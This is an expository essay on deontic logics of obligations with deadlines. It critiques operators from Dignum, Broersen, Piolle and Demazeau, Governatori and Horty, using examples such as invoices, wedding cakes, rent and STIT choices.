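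Under this definition, if p comes before d on every possible course of events, then p is obligatory by d. The sun will rise before Friday whatever anyone does, so it ought to rise before Friday. Similarly, if a burglar is climbing through a window and nothing can stop him, he is obliged to be in the house by midnight.

The same problem arises with the donor who gives €100 to a charity, although the new definition does better than the plain formula ¬d U p while the outcome is open. If he can still decide not to give, and not giving brings no violation, then O(p ≤ d) is correctly false. Once he gives, or once it is settled that he will, O(p ≤ d) becomes true, and the definition no longer separates his gift from a debt.

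According to the 2004 paper, the problem comes from considering the obligation only in terms of its violation conditions. Dignum and colleagues add that a causal link is missing. The definition ensures that non-compliance leads to a violation, but not that *only* non-compliance does. In the burglar's case, no course involves non-compliance, so the definition places no condition on Viol.

Such duties seem harmless as long as people use duties only to guide or check behaviour. An agent who plans around them will never act differently, because it will fulfil them anyway, and nobody who looks for breaches will find one. They stop being harmless when another rule refers to them. A tax rule might let a business deduct the payments it was obliged to make, or an employer might refund the expenses that a contract required. Under this definition, every gift would count as obligatory, and so qualify,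 once the donor had made it.

Piolle and Demazeau (2008), in *Obligations with deadlines and maintained interdictions in privacy regulation frameworks*, consider the flaw serious. They want software agents to follow rules about personal data, such as a rule that a service must inform users a week before it processes their data. Dignum and colleagues proposed a stricter "if and only if" definition, with lasting violations, as a remedy. Piolle and Demazeau object that this definition still lets one derive an obligation whenever the agent appears to respect it, which they call quite undesirable for agents supposed to be directed by norms.

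Their own operator does not use Viol to define the duty. It uses the O of standard deontic logic, with ideal alternatives that the model specifies separately from what actually happens. In simplified form, the agent has a duty to achieve p before a future date d if

O F(p ∧ F d)

is true at every moment until p or d. That is, until the agent acts or the date arrives, the agent ought to bring about p at some time before d. The donor who is certain to give tomorrow has no duty under this definition, because it does not follow from his giving tomorrow that he gives in the ideal alternatives.

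This solves most of the problem, but giving still creates a duty to give at the moment of the gift. The "until" in their definition can end immediately, so if p is true today and d is a future date, the whole formula is true today. Piolle and Demazeau rely on this feature to prove that O(⊤ ≤ d) always holds, which they want in order to match standard deontic logic.

In 2006, Broersen treated the flaw as an instance of what philosophers call the problem of settledness. He removed it with a "deliberate" operator, which requires the agent to have a way not to comply.

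### Marking success as well as failure

The constant Viol marks the moments when something has gone wrong. Before turning to agents' choices, Broersen and colleagues tried to repair the definition by adding a second constant, Idl (for "ideal"), to mark the moments when something has gone right. They then defined obligation by its success conditions.

The simplest success condition would be that whenever p comes about in time, the moment is ideal:

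¬E(¬d U (p ∧ ¬Idl)).

This condition mirrors the violation condition and has the corresponding flaw. It is trivially satisfied if p never happens on any course, so it makes every impossibility obligatory, just as the violation condition makes every certainty obligatory. For example, a customer who will certainly not fly to the moon by the thirtieth would have a duty to do so.

The paper's combined operator uses both constants, again with the "until" that counts its end point:

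¬E(¬(p ∧ Idl) U (d ∧ ¬Viol)).

Now p counts as compliance only if it occurs at an ideal moment. If d arrives before that has happened, Viol must be true. This is equivalent to O((p ∧ Idl) ≤ d) under the original definition, so it is easy to test.

In the invoice tree, suppose that s1, where the customer pays on time, is ideal, and that s2 is a violation as before. At s0 the customer still has a duty to pay. Now suppose that the customer also buys a newspaper at s0, on day 29, and at no other time. The original definition makes buying a newspaper by day 30 obligatory, because it has just happened. The combined definition avoids this result in this case, because day 29 is not ideal and the course through s1 reaches d with neither an ideal purchase nor a violation.

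But p → O(p ≤ d) was valid for every p, including p ∧ Idl, so under the combined definition p ∧ Idl still implies a duty to achieve p. Suppose the customer buys the newspaper on day 30 instead, on the way back from paying the invoice. The purchase takes place at s1, which is ideal because of the payment. The only other course leads to a violation at s2. At s0 the customer therefore has a duty to buy a newspaper by day 30.

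The problem is that Idl applies to moments, not acts, so whatever else happens at an ideal moment is treated as if it made the moment ideal. The paper's claim was only that considering success conditions might eliminate the unwanted property. Doing so eliminates it for p alone, but not for p at an ideal moment.

The repair also invalidates some trivial duties. O(d ≤ d) is valid under the original definition, since d cannot arrive before itself, but under the combined definition it fails at any moment where d is true and both Idl and Viol are false. O(⊤ ≤ d) is no longer valid either.

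Opinions differ on whether this is a loss. Piolle and Demazeau list O(⊤ ≤ d) among their requirements, while Broersen wants to exclude such duties because they give an agent nothing to decide. The combined operator meets neither demand, because whether O(⊤ ≤ d) holds depends on where Idl is true. In the invoice tree, O(⊤ ≤ d) is true at s0, so the customer who owes money is also obliged to make a tautology true by the deadline.

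This also makes more work for the modeller, who must mark every payment made in time as ideal. With Viol alone, they only had to record violations. If they forget to mark s1, then d holds at s1, Viol does not, and there is no ideal payment at or before s1. The customer's duty to pay then disappears on day 29, although s2 is still a violation.

### One constant for every duty

So far the invoice has been the only source of violations. In a larger model, the customer also has a rental contract, a library card and a driving licence, and a breach of any of them makes the same Viol true. The definition then produces false duties, because it restricts where Viol is true without regard to what makes it true.

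If the violation occurs at the deadline, then in the earlier example of the borrower who burned a library book due on day 21, Viol will be true on day 21 on every course. With d for day 21, this is AG(d → Viol), which is equivalent to O(⊥ ≤ d). Since we can weaken ⊥ to any p, the borrower now has a duty to do everything by day 21, including both getting a haircut and not getting one.

A violation need not be certain to have this effect. In the newspaper example, the customer bought the paper only on the course without a violation, and that was enough to produce it. Suppose the customer can either go into town on day 30, pay the invoice there and donate blood, or stay at home and do neither. The tree does not show whether the violation that occurs if the customer stays home is for the unpaid invoice or for the missing donation, so both payment and donation are obligatory in the model. To separate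 them, the model would need another course on which the customer pays without donating and no violation occurs.

The definition even produces a false obligation in every tree. O(p ≤ Viol) is valid for any p, because the deadline is Viol itself, so Viol is always true when the deadline arrives. This implies, for example, that everyone ought to get a haircut before their first violation. Broersen's 2006 paper lists the corresponding formula for his operator among the valid ones, without comment.

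The problem gets much worse if violations are permanent. The assumption that Viol, once true, stays true forever made chaining deadlines valid above. But if all obligations share the constant Viol, then after any violation, d → Viol is true at every later moment, for any d. After a single parking offence, a driver would have a duty to do everything by every deadline, and nothing would distinguish one duty from another.

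Using a separate constant for each agent does not help, since the parking offence and the invoice can involve the same person. Dignum and colleagues, whose Viol(a) has only the agent as a parameter, would like to tie each violation to a specific obligation incurred at a specific time. In their example, a tenant has a different obligation to pay rent each month. A unique identifier for each obligation would distinguish these obligations and record what caused a violation, so that the right sanction could follow.

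They also see a disadvantage in giving each norm a violation constant with its own identifier, because the logic then no longer relates norms that clash. For example, someone may be obliged to pay a conference fee and then, because of budget cuts, be forbidden to pay for any conference. These norms contradict each other, but with separate identifiers the contradiction disappears.

This drawback seems smaller than they suggest. Suppose that Viol1 belongs to the duty to pay and Viol2 to the prohibition. The two norms are consistent, but one can still check whether any course of action keeps both constants false. None does, since paying makes Viol2 true and not paying makes Viol1 true. Broersen (2006) reasons this way, with a separate "negative condition" for each duty. In his treatment of Chisholm's puzzle, two duties conflict without inconsistency, and the agent learns that one of the negative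 conditions is unavoidable and must choose which to accept.

Dignum and colleagues suggest a middle way, in which a violation has the same parameters as its obligation. A violation of "p by d" for agent a would replace the bare constant. One could then state logical relations between violations. For example, they ask whether a violation of "p by d" is also a violation of "p by e" whenever e implies d. As they point out, violations would then be modal operators themselves. The logic of violations would need its own axioms, so it would lose the simplicity of Anderson's constant.

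*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) indexes violations by norm. An agent has a duty to achieve p before d according to norm i under three conditions: d will eventually arrive, there will be no new violation of norm i before then, and there will be one at d if the agent has not seen to it that p. The second condition keeps violations at other dates from being confused with the one at d, but it also means that two duties with different deadlines cannot be in force at the same time. In the paper's example, a tenant does not yet have a duty to pay the rent for June while an earlier deadline is still to come. If the tenant might miss the May payment, there could be a violation before the end of June, so the June duty fails the second condition. The framework can therefore represent only the obligations that are currently "relevant".

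### Paying by January

Soldà and colleagues object that many logics turn a single obligation with a deadline into many obligations. If an obligation is written as an O in front of a temporal formula, then a customer's duty to pay by the end of January entails a duty to pay by the end of February, another to pay by the end of March, and so on for every later deadline. A customer who pays in January fulfils all of these duties, although only the first was stated. Violations multiply in the same way. It is then impossible to count how many obligations somebody has fulfilled or violated.

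They direct this objection at obligations of temporal formulas, not specifically at the 2004 operator. Whether it applies to that operator depends on what the deadline condition d means. If d is "January is over", it stays true from 1 February onwards. "February is over" implies d, so strengthening the deadline gives a duty to pay before February is over. If d is "today is 31 January", the duty to pay by the last day of February does not follow. The course that refuted chaining also refutes this inference, since it has a violation on 31 January, none on 28 February, and no payment.

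The operator makes obligatory whatever is certain to happen in time. Since 31 January comes before 28 February in any year, O(d ≤ e) holds trivially when d is the first date and e the second. If chaining were valid, every duty to pay by 31 January would therefore entail a duty to pay by 28 February. The failure of chaining, which looked like a defect, prevents duties from generating further duties with later deadlines in this way. It no longer does so if violations are made to last.

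Piolle and Demazeau, by contrast, require that one can derive a duty with a later deadline. They call this requirement monotony and take it from earlier work by Brunel and colleagues. It makes some sense, since a customer who must pay by January can hardly deny having to pay by February. But none of the three earlier operators they examine fully satisfies the requirement, so they settle for a weaker version, semi-monotony, which lets one derive the later deadline only if the agent meets the original one.

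They point out that, as a pleasant side effect, one missed deadline does not produce several violations. A customer who misses the January deadline does not also miss those in February and March. However, one payment can still fulfil several duties, since the customer who pays in January has also fulfilled the duties to pay by February and by March. A bank that charges for each breach could therefore use their operator, but a rating agency that scores customers by the number of duties they have fulfilled could not.

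Counting the moments at which Viol is true does not give the number of broken duties either. If d stays true after the deadline, a single unpaid invoice makes Viol true every day until payment, so the count measures how late the customer is. If two invoices fall due on the same day and the customer pays neither, there is one moment of violation but two broken duties.

Giving each stated duty its own constant would make the count of breaches much better. Any duty derived from the January rule by strengthening its deadline would share that rule's constant, so together they would count as one breach. The count would cover violated rules rather than true formulas or moments when something is wrong. This answers much of the objection without banning the derivations, but the program must keep a list of the rules that people actually stated.

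Soldà and colleagues prevent the derivations instead. They represent each temporal obligation with a special atom, which they call a "repeater", and other temporal obligations follow from it only if someone writes a rule for this. They acknowledge that this limited ability to derive obligations may be a drawback.

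## Deciding what remains after a missed deadline

After a missed deadline, the duty may persist, as with the unpaid invoice, or lapse, as with the wedding cake. Dignum and colleagues draw the same contrast between a conference paper, which has no effect if it arrives late, and a traffic fine, which the driver must still pay after the end-of-month deadline. They also mention duties that repeat, like monthly mortgage payments. A missed deadline can also create a new duty, such as paying a late fee, whether or not the old one persists.

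### What the deadline is for

The wording of a rule does not usually settle what remains after a missed deadline. "Deliver the cake by Saturday" and "pay by Saturday" have the same form. According to Governatori and colleagues, the difference depends on conventions about the goal behind the deadline. On Sunday the couple who ordered the cake have no guests to feed, but money is still just as useful to a creditor.

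Whether the duty to bring about p survives a missed deadline depends on the purpose of the deadline, which can differ from the purpose of the duty. The conference organisers need a fixed set of papers to send to reviewers, so they refuse a late paper even though it is as good on Tuesday as it was on Monday. Asking only whether anyone would still want p the day after therefore gives the wrong answer for the conference. The deadline on an invoice is there to get the money sooner, and if the debt lapsed on day 31, customers would have a strong reason to wait.

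Other cases fall in between. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a student assignment that loses marks for every day it is late. The duty still holds after the deadline, but fulfilling it is worth less each day.

### Choosing d

The basic CTL operator, A((d → Viol) W p), has no separate setting for whether an obligation lapses or persists after the deadline, so this depends on how long d stays true. Suppose p is due on day 3 and Viol is true only where the definition requires it.

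| Meaning of d | Days in breach if p comes on day 5 | Days in breach if p never comes |
|---|---|---|
| "today is day 3" | 3 | 3 |
| "today is day 3 or later" | 3 and 4 | 3 and every later day |
| "today is one of days 3 to 10" | 3 and 4 | 3 to 10 |

If d is a single instant, late fulfilment makes no difference, which fits the cake example. If d means "day 3 or later", late fulfilment ends the breach, which fits the bill example. The last row would fit a lecturer who accepts late essays for a week and then stops.

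The formula still holds after the deadline in every case, but when d is a single instant it holds only trivially. On day 4 there are no d-moments left, so O(p ≤ d) is true for every p. A program that checks on day 4 whether the baker still ought to deliver the cake gets the answer yes, but it would get the same answer for any other action.

CTL operators describe only the present and future, so the modeller cannot use them to define "dinner has already begun" from "dinner begins now". To keep a duty in force after an event like dinner begins, the modeller has to add a separate proposition that becomes true at that moment and stays true.

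Hindriks and van Riemsdijk instead make the choice explicit. Their normative system lists the norms whose obligations end at the deadline, such as the one about the cake. When the deadline of an unfulfilled obligation passes, the state receives a permanent violation label. If the norm is on the list, the obligation label disappears at the same moment. Otherwise, it stays until the agent fulfils the obligation or another norm cancels it.

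A customer who still has not paid on day 35 therefore has both labels, and one who paid late has only the violation label. The baker who never delivered also has only the violation label, so you cannot tell from the labels in a single state whether somebody eventually complied. But the violation label includes the deadline, so a lecturer who knows the submission date can work out how many marks to deduct.

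The explicit list seems better for contracts. A lawyer can read it and object that one of the norms should not lapse, whereas the choice of d is hidden in the meaning of a proposition.

### Violations that last for ever

The stricter definition that Dignum and colleagues proposed, to stop timely acts from counting as duties, permits a violation *only* if the agent fails to comply. Let [a]p mean that agent a sees to it that p, which takes one step. The agent has the duty if, on every course of events from now,

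- d eventually occurs, and Viol(a) is false until it does;
- either a sees to it that p before d first occurs, and from then on Viol(a) is false for ever, or a does not, and Viol(a) is true for ever from the first d-moment.

In CTL this becomes

Under the formula A( ((¬Viol(a) ∧ ¬d) U d) ∧ ( (¬d U (¬d ∧ [a]p ∧ AG ¬Viol(a))) ∨ ((¬[a]p ∧ ¬d) U (d ∧ AG Viol(a))) ) ), the deadline d eventually arrives on every path, and agent a is not in violation before it. If a sees to it that p before d, a is never in violation afterwards. If a does not, a is in violation from d onwards, even if a sees to it that p later.

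Requiring d to occur excludes the void duty O(p ≤ ⊥), but it also excludes some ordinary duties. If the couple might never marry, there is a possible course of events on which d, the wedding, never comes, so the baker has no duty to deliver a cake before it. Using a calendar date as the deadline avoids this problem.

The paper claims that under this definition the deadline always discharges the duty. This is right if d is a single instant, because on the next day d will not occur again and the formula is false, but it seems wrong if d stays true. When d is already true, the whole formula reduces to AG Viol(a), so after a missed deadline it stays true forever, whatever p is and even if the agent has since done p. For example, a customer who paid on day 40 would still have the "duty" on day 400.

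Dignum and colleagues made violations persist so that the logic would keep a record of them. They acknowledge that this fits badly with common practice, in which an offender can make up for a violation by accepting a sanction. For example, a driver who has paid a speeding fine is no longer in the same position as one who has not. They suggest dropping the persistent violations and adding an axiom by which each violation triggers a sanction. Using two propositions would also work, a permanent one to record that the violation occurred and a temporary one to record that it is still outstanding.

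### Two deadlines and one constant

Lasting violations cause a worse problem when the agent has two duties. Suppose Ben must return a library book by day 2 and pay his electricity bill by day 5, and both duties use the constant Viol(Ben). The stricter definition is meant to make both duties true on day 0. Ben might fulfil both duties, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each duty restricts where Viol(Ben) can be true.

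| What Ben does | Required by the book duty | Required by the bill duty | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both deadlines | never in violation | never in violation | yes |
| Misses only the book | in violation from day 2 | never in violation | no |
| Misses only the bill | never in violation | in violation from day 5 | no |
| Misses both | in violation from day 2 | in violation from day 5, not before | no |

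If Ben misses both deadlines, for example, the book duty requires Viol(Ben) to be true on days 2, 3 and 4, and the bill duty requires it to be false on those days. So if both formulas are true on day 0, the only possible course is the one on which he meets both deadlines. He cannot violate either duty, and the norms have become hard constraints. If the model includes a course on which he misses a deadline, the formulas cannot both be true, and one of the duties disappears.

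The definition has the same effect over a longer period. Once Ben has fulfilled one duty, he can never be in violation again, not even for a parking offence. Once he has violated one, he can never acquire another with a future deadline, since that would require Viol(Ben) to be false now. With the basic operator, a shared and permanent Viol instead gave the offender a duty to do everything.

Giving each duty its own constant solves this. If Ben misses the book's deadline, Viol(book) is true from day 2, while Viol(bill) stays false at least until day 5. All four courses are then possible.

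Dignum and colleagues worry that separate constants hide conflicts between duties. This worry is less serious here, because the shared constant is an unreliable way to detect conflicts. It makes the book and the bill incompatible, although Ben can easily deal with both in one afternoon. A contradiction between two such formulas is therefore not evidence that the duties clash.

### Sixteen kinds of deadline

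Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by whether the rule is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achieving or maintaining something, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether the rule persists after the deadline. They think nine of the sixteen possible combinations make sense.

| Kind of rule | Explicit sanction | Persists | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to achieve | yes | yes | pay the invoice, or pay a fine as well |
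| Obligation to achieve | yes | no | deliver the cake, or lose the right to payment |
| Obligation to achieve | no | yes | pay the invoice |
| Obligation to achieve | no | no | arrive before dinner |
| Obligation to maintain | yes | no | keep a positive balance, or lose access to the account |
| Obligation to maintain | no | no | keep a positive balance |
| Permission to achieve | no | no | return a product within 30 days |
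| Permission to maintain | yes | no | stay overdrawn for 30 days, then pay interest |
| Permission to maintain | no | no | stay overdrawn for 30 days |

They exclude the other seven for two reasons. First, permissions and obligations to maintain something end at the deadline by definition, so they cannot persist after it. Second, nobody imposes a sanction on a customer for not using the right to return a product. The customer just loses the opportunity, like the traveller in another of their examples, who misses the last train to Rome in a case that involves no norm.

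When a permission ends, an older duty may return. If a customer is permitted to be overdrawn for 30 days, the duty to keep a positive balance returns on day 31, because "not permitted to be overdrawn" is equivalent to "obliged not to be overdrawn". This explains how a permission can have a sanction attached to it.

Obligations to achieve something may or may not survive the deadline, both with and without a fine, so we can't tell from a fine whether the duty survives. The paper concludes that its rules can represent each possible type of deadline, but this is true only of the types that the four questions distinguish. None of the questions covers repetition, and the duty to submit an essay that the lecturer will accept for one more week is neither persistent nor non-persistent.

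In *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) gave the typology a modest test by analysing a real contract for the rental of a berth in a Dutch marina. The marina had to keep the berth free for the renter from April to November, and the renter had to pay within ten weekdays of receiving the invoice. They found no achievement obligation that lapsed at its deadline. Most obligations had explicit sanctions. The exceptions were the harbour rules on noise, waste and safety, where the implicit sanction was removal from the marina.

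### Running the invoice rules

The typology comes with rule templates in defeasible logic. For the invoice, Governatori and colleagues use three rules, where ":" attaches a time or an interval and *max* is the end of time:

1. invoice : t ⇒ O pay : [t, max]
2. O pay : t, pay : t ⤳ ¬O pay : t + 1
3. invoice : t, O pay : t + 31 ⇒ viol : t + 31

Rule 1 starts the duty and lets it run indefinitely. Rule 2 is meant to end the duty after payment. It is a *defeater*, marked by ⤳, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Rule 3 checks whether the duty is still in force on day 31.

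Suppose the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer never pays. Rule 1 gives a duty to pay on every day from day 0, and nothing blocks it. On day 31 the duty is still in force, so rule 3 gives a violation. A further rule, viol : t ⇒ O fine : [t, max], then adds a duty to pay a fine from day 31 on. The original duty to pay the invoice also continues.

The basic CTL operator cannot produce a result in which the violation occurs only on day 31 but the customer still owes the money afterwards. The rules record the violation separately from the duty.

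Now suppose that the customer pays on day 20. Rule 2 as printed does not prevent a violation, although according to the paper it does so by ending the duty on day 21. Its conclusion concerns only day t + 1, which is day 21. To derive a duty on day 31, the logic needs an applicable rule that covers that day and no undefeated rule to the contrary that also covers it. Rule 1 covers day 31, and rule 2 does not block it there. The duty therefore returns on day 22 and still holds on day 31, so under rule 3 a customer who paid ten days early is in violation.

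The rule also fails if "pay" is read as a state that stays true, as in "the customer has paid", because the duty then returns every other day. On day 20 the duty and the payment are both true, so rule 2 blocks the duty on day 21. Rule 2 does not apply on day 21, because there is no duty that day, so the duty returns on day 22. After that, it holds only on even days. There is no violation on day 31 only because 31 is odd. If the customer had paid on day 19, the duty would hold on odd days instead, and there would be a violation on day 31.

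The marina paper, from the same year and the same four authors, has a better version:

O pay : t, pay : t ⤳ ¬O pay : [t + 1, max].

This blocks the duty on every later day, so a customer who pays on day 20 has no duty to pay after that. The correction is small and is surely what was intended in both papers. But a program that copied the earlier template would send reminders to people who had already paid, and the rules for the cake use the same template.

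The corrected rule gives the wrong result if a second invoice arrives, say on day 40. Rule 1 supports a new duty to pay from that day, but the payment on day 20 still blocks every duty to pay from day 21 onward, so the customer owes nothing. Payments and duties need to be indexed, not just violations, so that paying invoice 1 ends only the duty to pay invoice 1.

For the cake, only the starting rule is different:

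order : t, wedding : t′ ⇒ O cake : [t, t′].

The duty now ends with the wedding, whether or not anyone delivers a cake. If a customer orders a cake on day 0 for a wedding on day 12 and no cake arrives, the baker is in violation on day 12 and has no duty from day 13. A cake that arrives on day 12 is also too late, because delivery ends the duty only on the following day. To allow delivery on the morning of the wedding, the model has to use hours instead of days.

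### What sanctions add

A sanction can be another duty, such as the duty to pay a late fee. But the rule for the fee sets no deadline, and nobody can violate a duty to pay some day, just as nobody can violate the smoker's duty to stop some day. So the fee needs a deadline, and there must be a sanction for missing it. Governatori and colleagues call the result a cascade of obligations.

The cascade has to end, presumably with a sanction that does not depend on the offender's cooperation. For example, when a customer fails to keep a positive balance, the bank blocks the account. This changes the facts without giving the customer a new duty to violate.

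The sanction for a missing cake instead releases the couple from their own duty to pay. In the paper's example, this duty is one of the given facts, and the baker's violation on day 12 is supposed to cancel it from day 13. This does not follow under the paper's own proof conditions, because no rule can override a fact in defeasible logic. For the cancellation to work, the duty to pay would have to come from an ordinary rule that the sanction outranks, which is an alternative mentioned in the paper.

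Even then, the sanction rule needs a small repair. One of its premises is that the couple must pay from day 12 until the end of time, and its conclusion is that from day 13 they need not. This conclusion contradicts the premise, so the logic can never establish that the rule applies. Requiring only that the duty to pay exists on day 12 would fix this.

### Duties that repeat

For monthly rent, it is easy to write a rule that creates a new duty at the start of each month:

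AG(m → O(p ≤ e)),

where m is true on the first day of a month, e on the last day, and p means that the tenant pays a month's rent. Suppose that the tenant misses May and makes one payment on 10 June. There is a violation on 31 May, as there should be. But the payment also fulfils the duty for June, so on 1 July the tenant has paid one month's rent for two months and is up to date. As with the second invoice, the formula needs a different p for each month.

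Hindriks and van Riemsdijk store each duty as a pair of a content and a deadline. They say this is enough to represent a driver who gets a second 50-euro fine while the first is still unpaid. The deadlines do distinguish the two duties, but the rule for fulfilment removes every pair with a given content as soon as that content is true, whatever the deadline. If both contents are "the driver pays 50 euros", one payment settles both fines.

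A repeated trigger is not always meant to create a new duty. Suppose people must leave a building within ten minutes of the alarm ringing, and the alarm keeps ringing. Read literally, the norm starts a new ten-minute period at each moment of ringing. To prevent this, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk add a *blocking* relation between norms, which lets the alarm norm block itself while the duty from the first ring is in force.

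In another of their examples, a person announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within ten minutes, and repeats the announcement two minutes later. They think the new deadline arguably replaces the old one, and they represent this with a *cancelling* relation. They require every chain of replacements to be finite, though it may still be very long, because otherwise a teacher who kept telling the children every five minutes to be back within ten minutes would never set a deadline that took effect.

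Neither relation fits fines, since the driver must pay both. So the designer of a recurring norm has to decide whether a new trigger adds a duty, does nothing, or restarts the time limit. The norm's wording rarely makes this clear. For example, both evacuation rules allow ten minutes.

Dignum and colleagues refer to Mark Brown's work on "standing obligations" when discussing duties that outlive their deadlines. Brown's 1996 paper concerned "simply dischargeable" obligations, which an agent can end by fulfilling them once. An overdue fine is still simply dischargeable, because one late payment ends it. The tenant's general duty to pay rent is closer to a standing obligation, because paying for May ends only the duty for May, and the general duty produces another one in June.

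### Carrying an unmet duty forward

In some logics, a duty can be lost even before its deadline. Suppose a customer must pay today or tomorrow and does not pay today. Clearly, the customer must then pay tomorrow. The basic CTL operator yields this conclusion, but a logic that uses ideal alternatives may not.

Broersen and Brunel (2007), in *Preservation of obligations in a temporal and deontic framework*, start from a "product" of temporal and deontic logic. In such a product there are complete histories, each with its own sequence of moments, and O φ is true now if φ is true at the present moment of every ideal history. Let there be two ideal histories for the customer:

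- In history A, the customer pays today and not tomorrow.
- In history B, the customer pays tomorrow and not today.

The duty to pay today or tomorrow, O(p ∨ X p), holds today because the customer pays on one of the two days in both histories. But O p is false tomorrow, because in history A the ideal customer has already paid and does not pay again. A real customer who does not pay today therefore has no duty to pay tomorrow.

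Broersen and Brunel solve this by considering only the ideal histories that share the same past as the actual one. By tomorrow, history A no longer qualifies, because the customer paid today in that history. Only history B is left, so O p is true. An unmet duty therefore passes from one day to the next, a property they call preservation.

This works as long as some ideal history matches what has happened. If the customer doesn't pay tomorrow either, neither A nor B matches the customer's past. Broersen and Brunel find that duties carry over exactly when the agent is not violating a duty about the present. When the agent is violating one, the logic switches to a lower level of ideality, meaning histories that are less than perfect.

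The duties that remain after a missed deadline then depend on the histories at that lower level. If the customer pays late in all of them, the debt survives. If the baker refunds the couple in all of them and delivers a cake in none, a duty to refund replaces the duty to deliver. So the logic guarantees that a duty lasts until its deadline, but the modeller has to decide whether it lasts any longer. The modeller must also make sure that unrelated duties survive the switch to the lower level. For a customer who is late with an invoice to still have a duty to return a library book, the customer must return the book in all the less-than-perfect histories too.

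Related work tries to mechanize such reasoning. In *A State/Event Temporal Deontic Logic*, Brunel, Bodeveix and Filali (2006) studied how obligations interact with time when one operator is nested inside another, and defined a separate operator for deadlines. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* concerns algorithms for logics in which unmet duties carry over, with security policies as the application. For example, if a policy requires a system to delete a file within a week, anyone who checks the system on day 5 needs to know that the duty from day 1 is still in force.

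## Tying the obligation to an agent and its choices

Carla has to write the introduction of a joint paper by Friday. By Wednesday she hasn't, so her co-author David writes it himself. Dignum and colleagues use a case like this to ask whether Carla has fulfilled her duty. If p means that the introduction exists, then her duty is fulfilled under O(p ≤ d), because the formula does not specify who must make p true. They conclude that if the duty is personal, the achievement must be personal too, so their definition uses "a sees to it that p" in place of p. Under this definition, Carla is in violation on Friday even though the introduction exists, because she did not see to it that p.

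An invoice seems different. If the customer's brother pays it, the creditor usually has no complaint, but if nobody pays, only the customer is in breach. A modeller therefore has to decide who is to blame if p does not come about and whose action counts as achieving p. For a take-home exam, the student takes the blame and only the student's own work counts. For an invoice, the customer takes the blame but anyone may pay. The introduction could be modelled either way, since a journal editor does not care who wrote it but David might.

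Under the personal reading, a helper can cause a breach. If David's text leaves nothing for Carla to write, then from Wednesday on she cannot avoid a violation on Friday. Most people would probably say that David released her, or that she now owes him a favour. A logic needs a further rule to match these judgements.

### Moments, histories and choices

The phrase "sees to it that" comes from STIT logic. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, give a compact version for discrete time. Moments form a tree, and a *history* is one complete path through it. Formulas are true or false at a pair m/h, where h is a history that passes through the moment m. At each moment, an agent's *choices* divide the histories through that moment into groups that do not overlap. An agent who acts selects a group and not a single history, because the rest depends on other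 agents and on later choices. Then:

- □φ ("it is settled that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.
- [a]φ ("a sees to it that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice of a as h.

Every combination of different agents' choices must be possible, so no agent can take away another's options by acting. Also, if two histories still coincide at a later moment, nobody can choose between them now.

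On Wednesday, Carla and David each decide whether to write. X p means that the introduction exists on Thursday.

| Carla | David | X p | [Carla]X p | [David]X p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes | writes | true | true | true |
| writes | does not | true | true | false |
| does not | writes | true | false | true |
| does not | does not | false | false | false |

When only David writes, Carla does not see to it that the introduction exists, because her choice not to write also allows the history in which neither of them writes.

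The formula [a]X p means that acting now makes p true at the next moment, which is the timing Dignum and colleagues want. (The previous section wrote this as [a]p. From here on, [a] alone is the usual STIT operator, which *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) describes as instantaneous because it covers what an agent can directly see to at a given moment.) Under Dignum and colleagues' definition, Carla can still write on Thursday, which makes p true on Friday, but Friday is too late to start.

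Their trees are CTL trees, however, in which the truth of a formula at a state does not depend on which branch follows. If "Carla is writing" is true at a state, it is already settled there, and she must have made the decision in the state before. In STIT, the truth of a formula can differ between histories through the same moment, so STIT can describe a choice at the moment when the agent makes it.

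The operator [a] has a defect for the present purpose. On Thursday the introduction exists, so p is true on every history, including every history in Carla's choice. It follows that [Carla]p is true, and David's work fulfils her duty after all. The *deliberative* operator avoids this by adding that φ is not settled:

[a dstit]φ := [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ.

To express a personal deadline duty in STIT, one can use this operator or choose a p that names the agent, such as "Carla has written an introduction".

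### Comparing choices

John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* gives each history a value to determine what an agent *ought* to do. The lecture slides *Logics of agency* (2018), from the EASSS summer school on agent systems, begin with Chisholm's idea that an agent ought to see to it that φ if it ought to be that the agent sees to it that φ. If there are finitely many histories, this means that the agent sees to it that φ on all of the best ones.

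Deriving an agent's obligations from the single best history gives a bad result for gambling. Suppose a man can either keep his five dollars or bet them and end up with ten or nothing. In the best history he bets and wins, so by this rule he ought to bet, although he has no control over whether he wins.

Horty compares choices instead. One choice is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open is at least as valuable as every history the other leaves open. It *dominates* the other if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. An agent with finitely many choices ought to see to it that φ if every undominated choice guarantees φ. Betting leaves open histories worth ten and zero, and not betting leaves open only histories worth five, so neither choice dominates and the man has no duty either way. If winning only returned his stake, not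 betting would dominate, and he ought not to bet.

### A payment due on Tuesday

Suppose a customer can pay on Monday or on Tuesday, and the payment is due on Tuesday. There are three histories: payment on Monday, payment on Tuesday, and no payment. Let a history have value 1 if the customer pays on time and 0 otherwise. We would expect that on Monday the customer has a duty to pay by Tuesday, on whichever day is convenient.

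Chisholm's reading does not give this duty. The customer pays on both of the best histories, so it ought to be that the payment arrives by Tuesday. But on one of them the customer waits on Monday, and waiting does not guarantee payment. So on Monday it is false that the customer ought to see to it that the payment arrives by Tuesday. Waiting breaks no duty, and the customer has a duty to act only on Tuesday, at the last chance to pay.

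Horty's comparison of choices errs in the other direction: it implies that the customer ought to pay on Monday, a day before the payment is due. Paying on Monday dominates because it guarantees value 1, while waiting leaves open both 1 and 0. The comparison treats the customer's decision on Tuesday as something that might go either way, like the gambler's luck. If keeping the money for another day has some value, so that the three histories are worth 1, 2 and 0, then neither choice dominates, and the duty again appears only on Tuesday.

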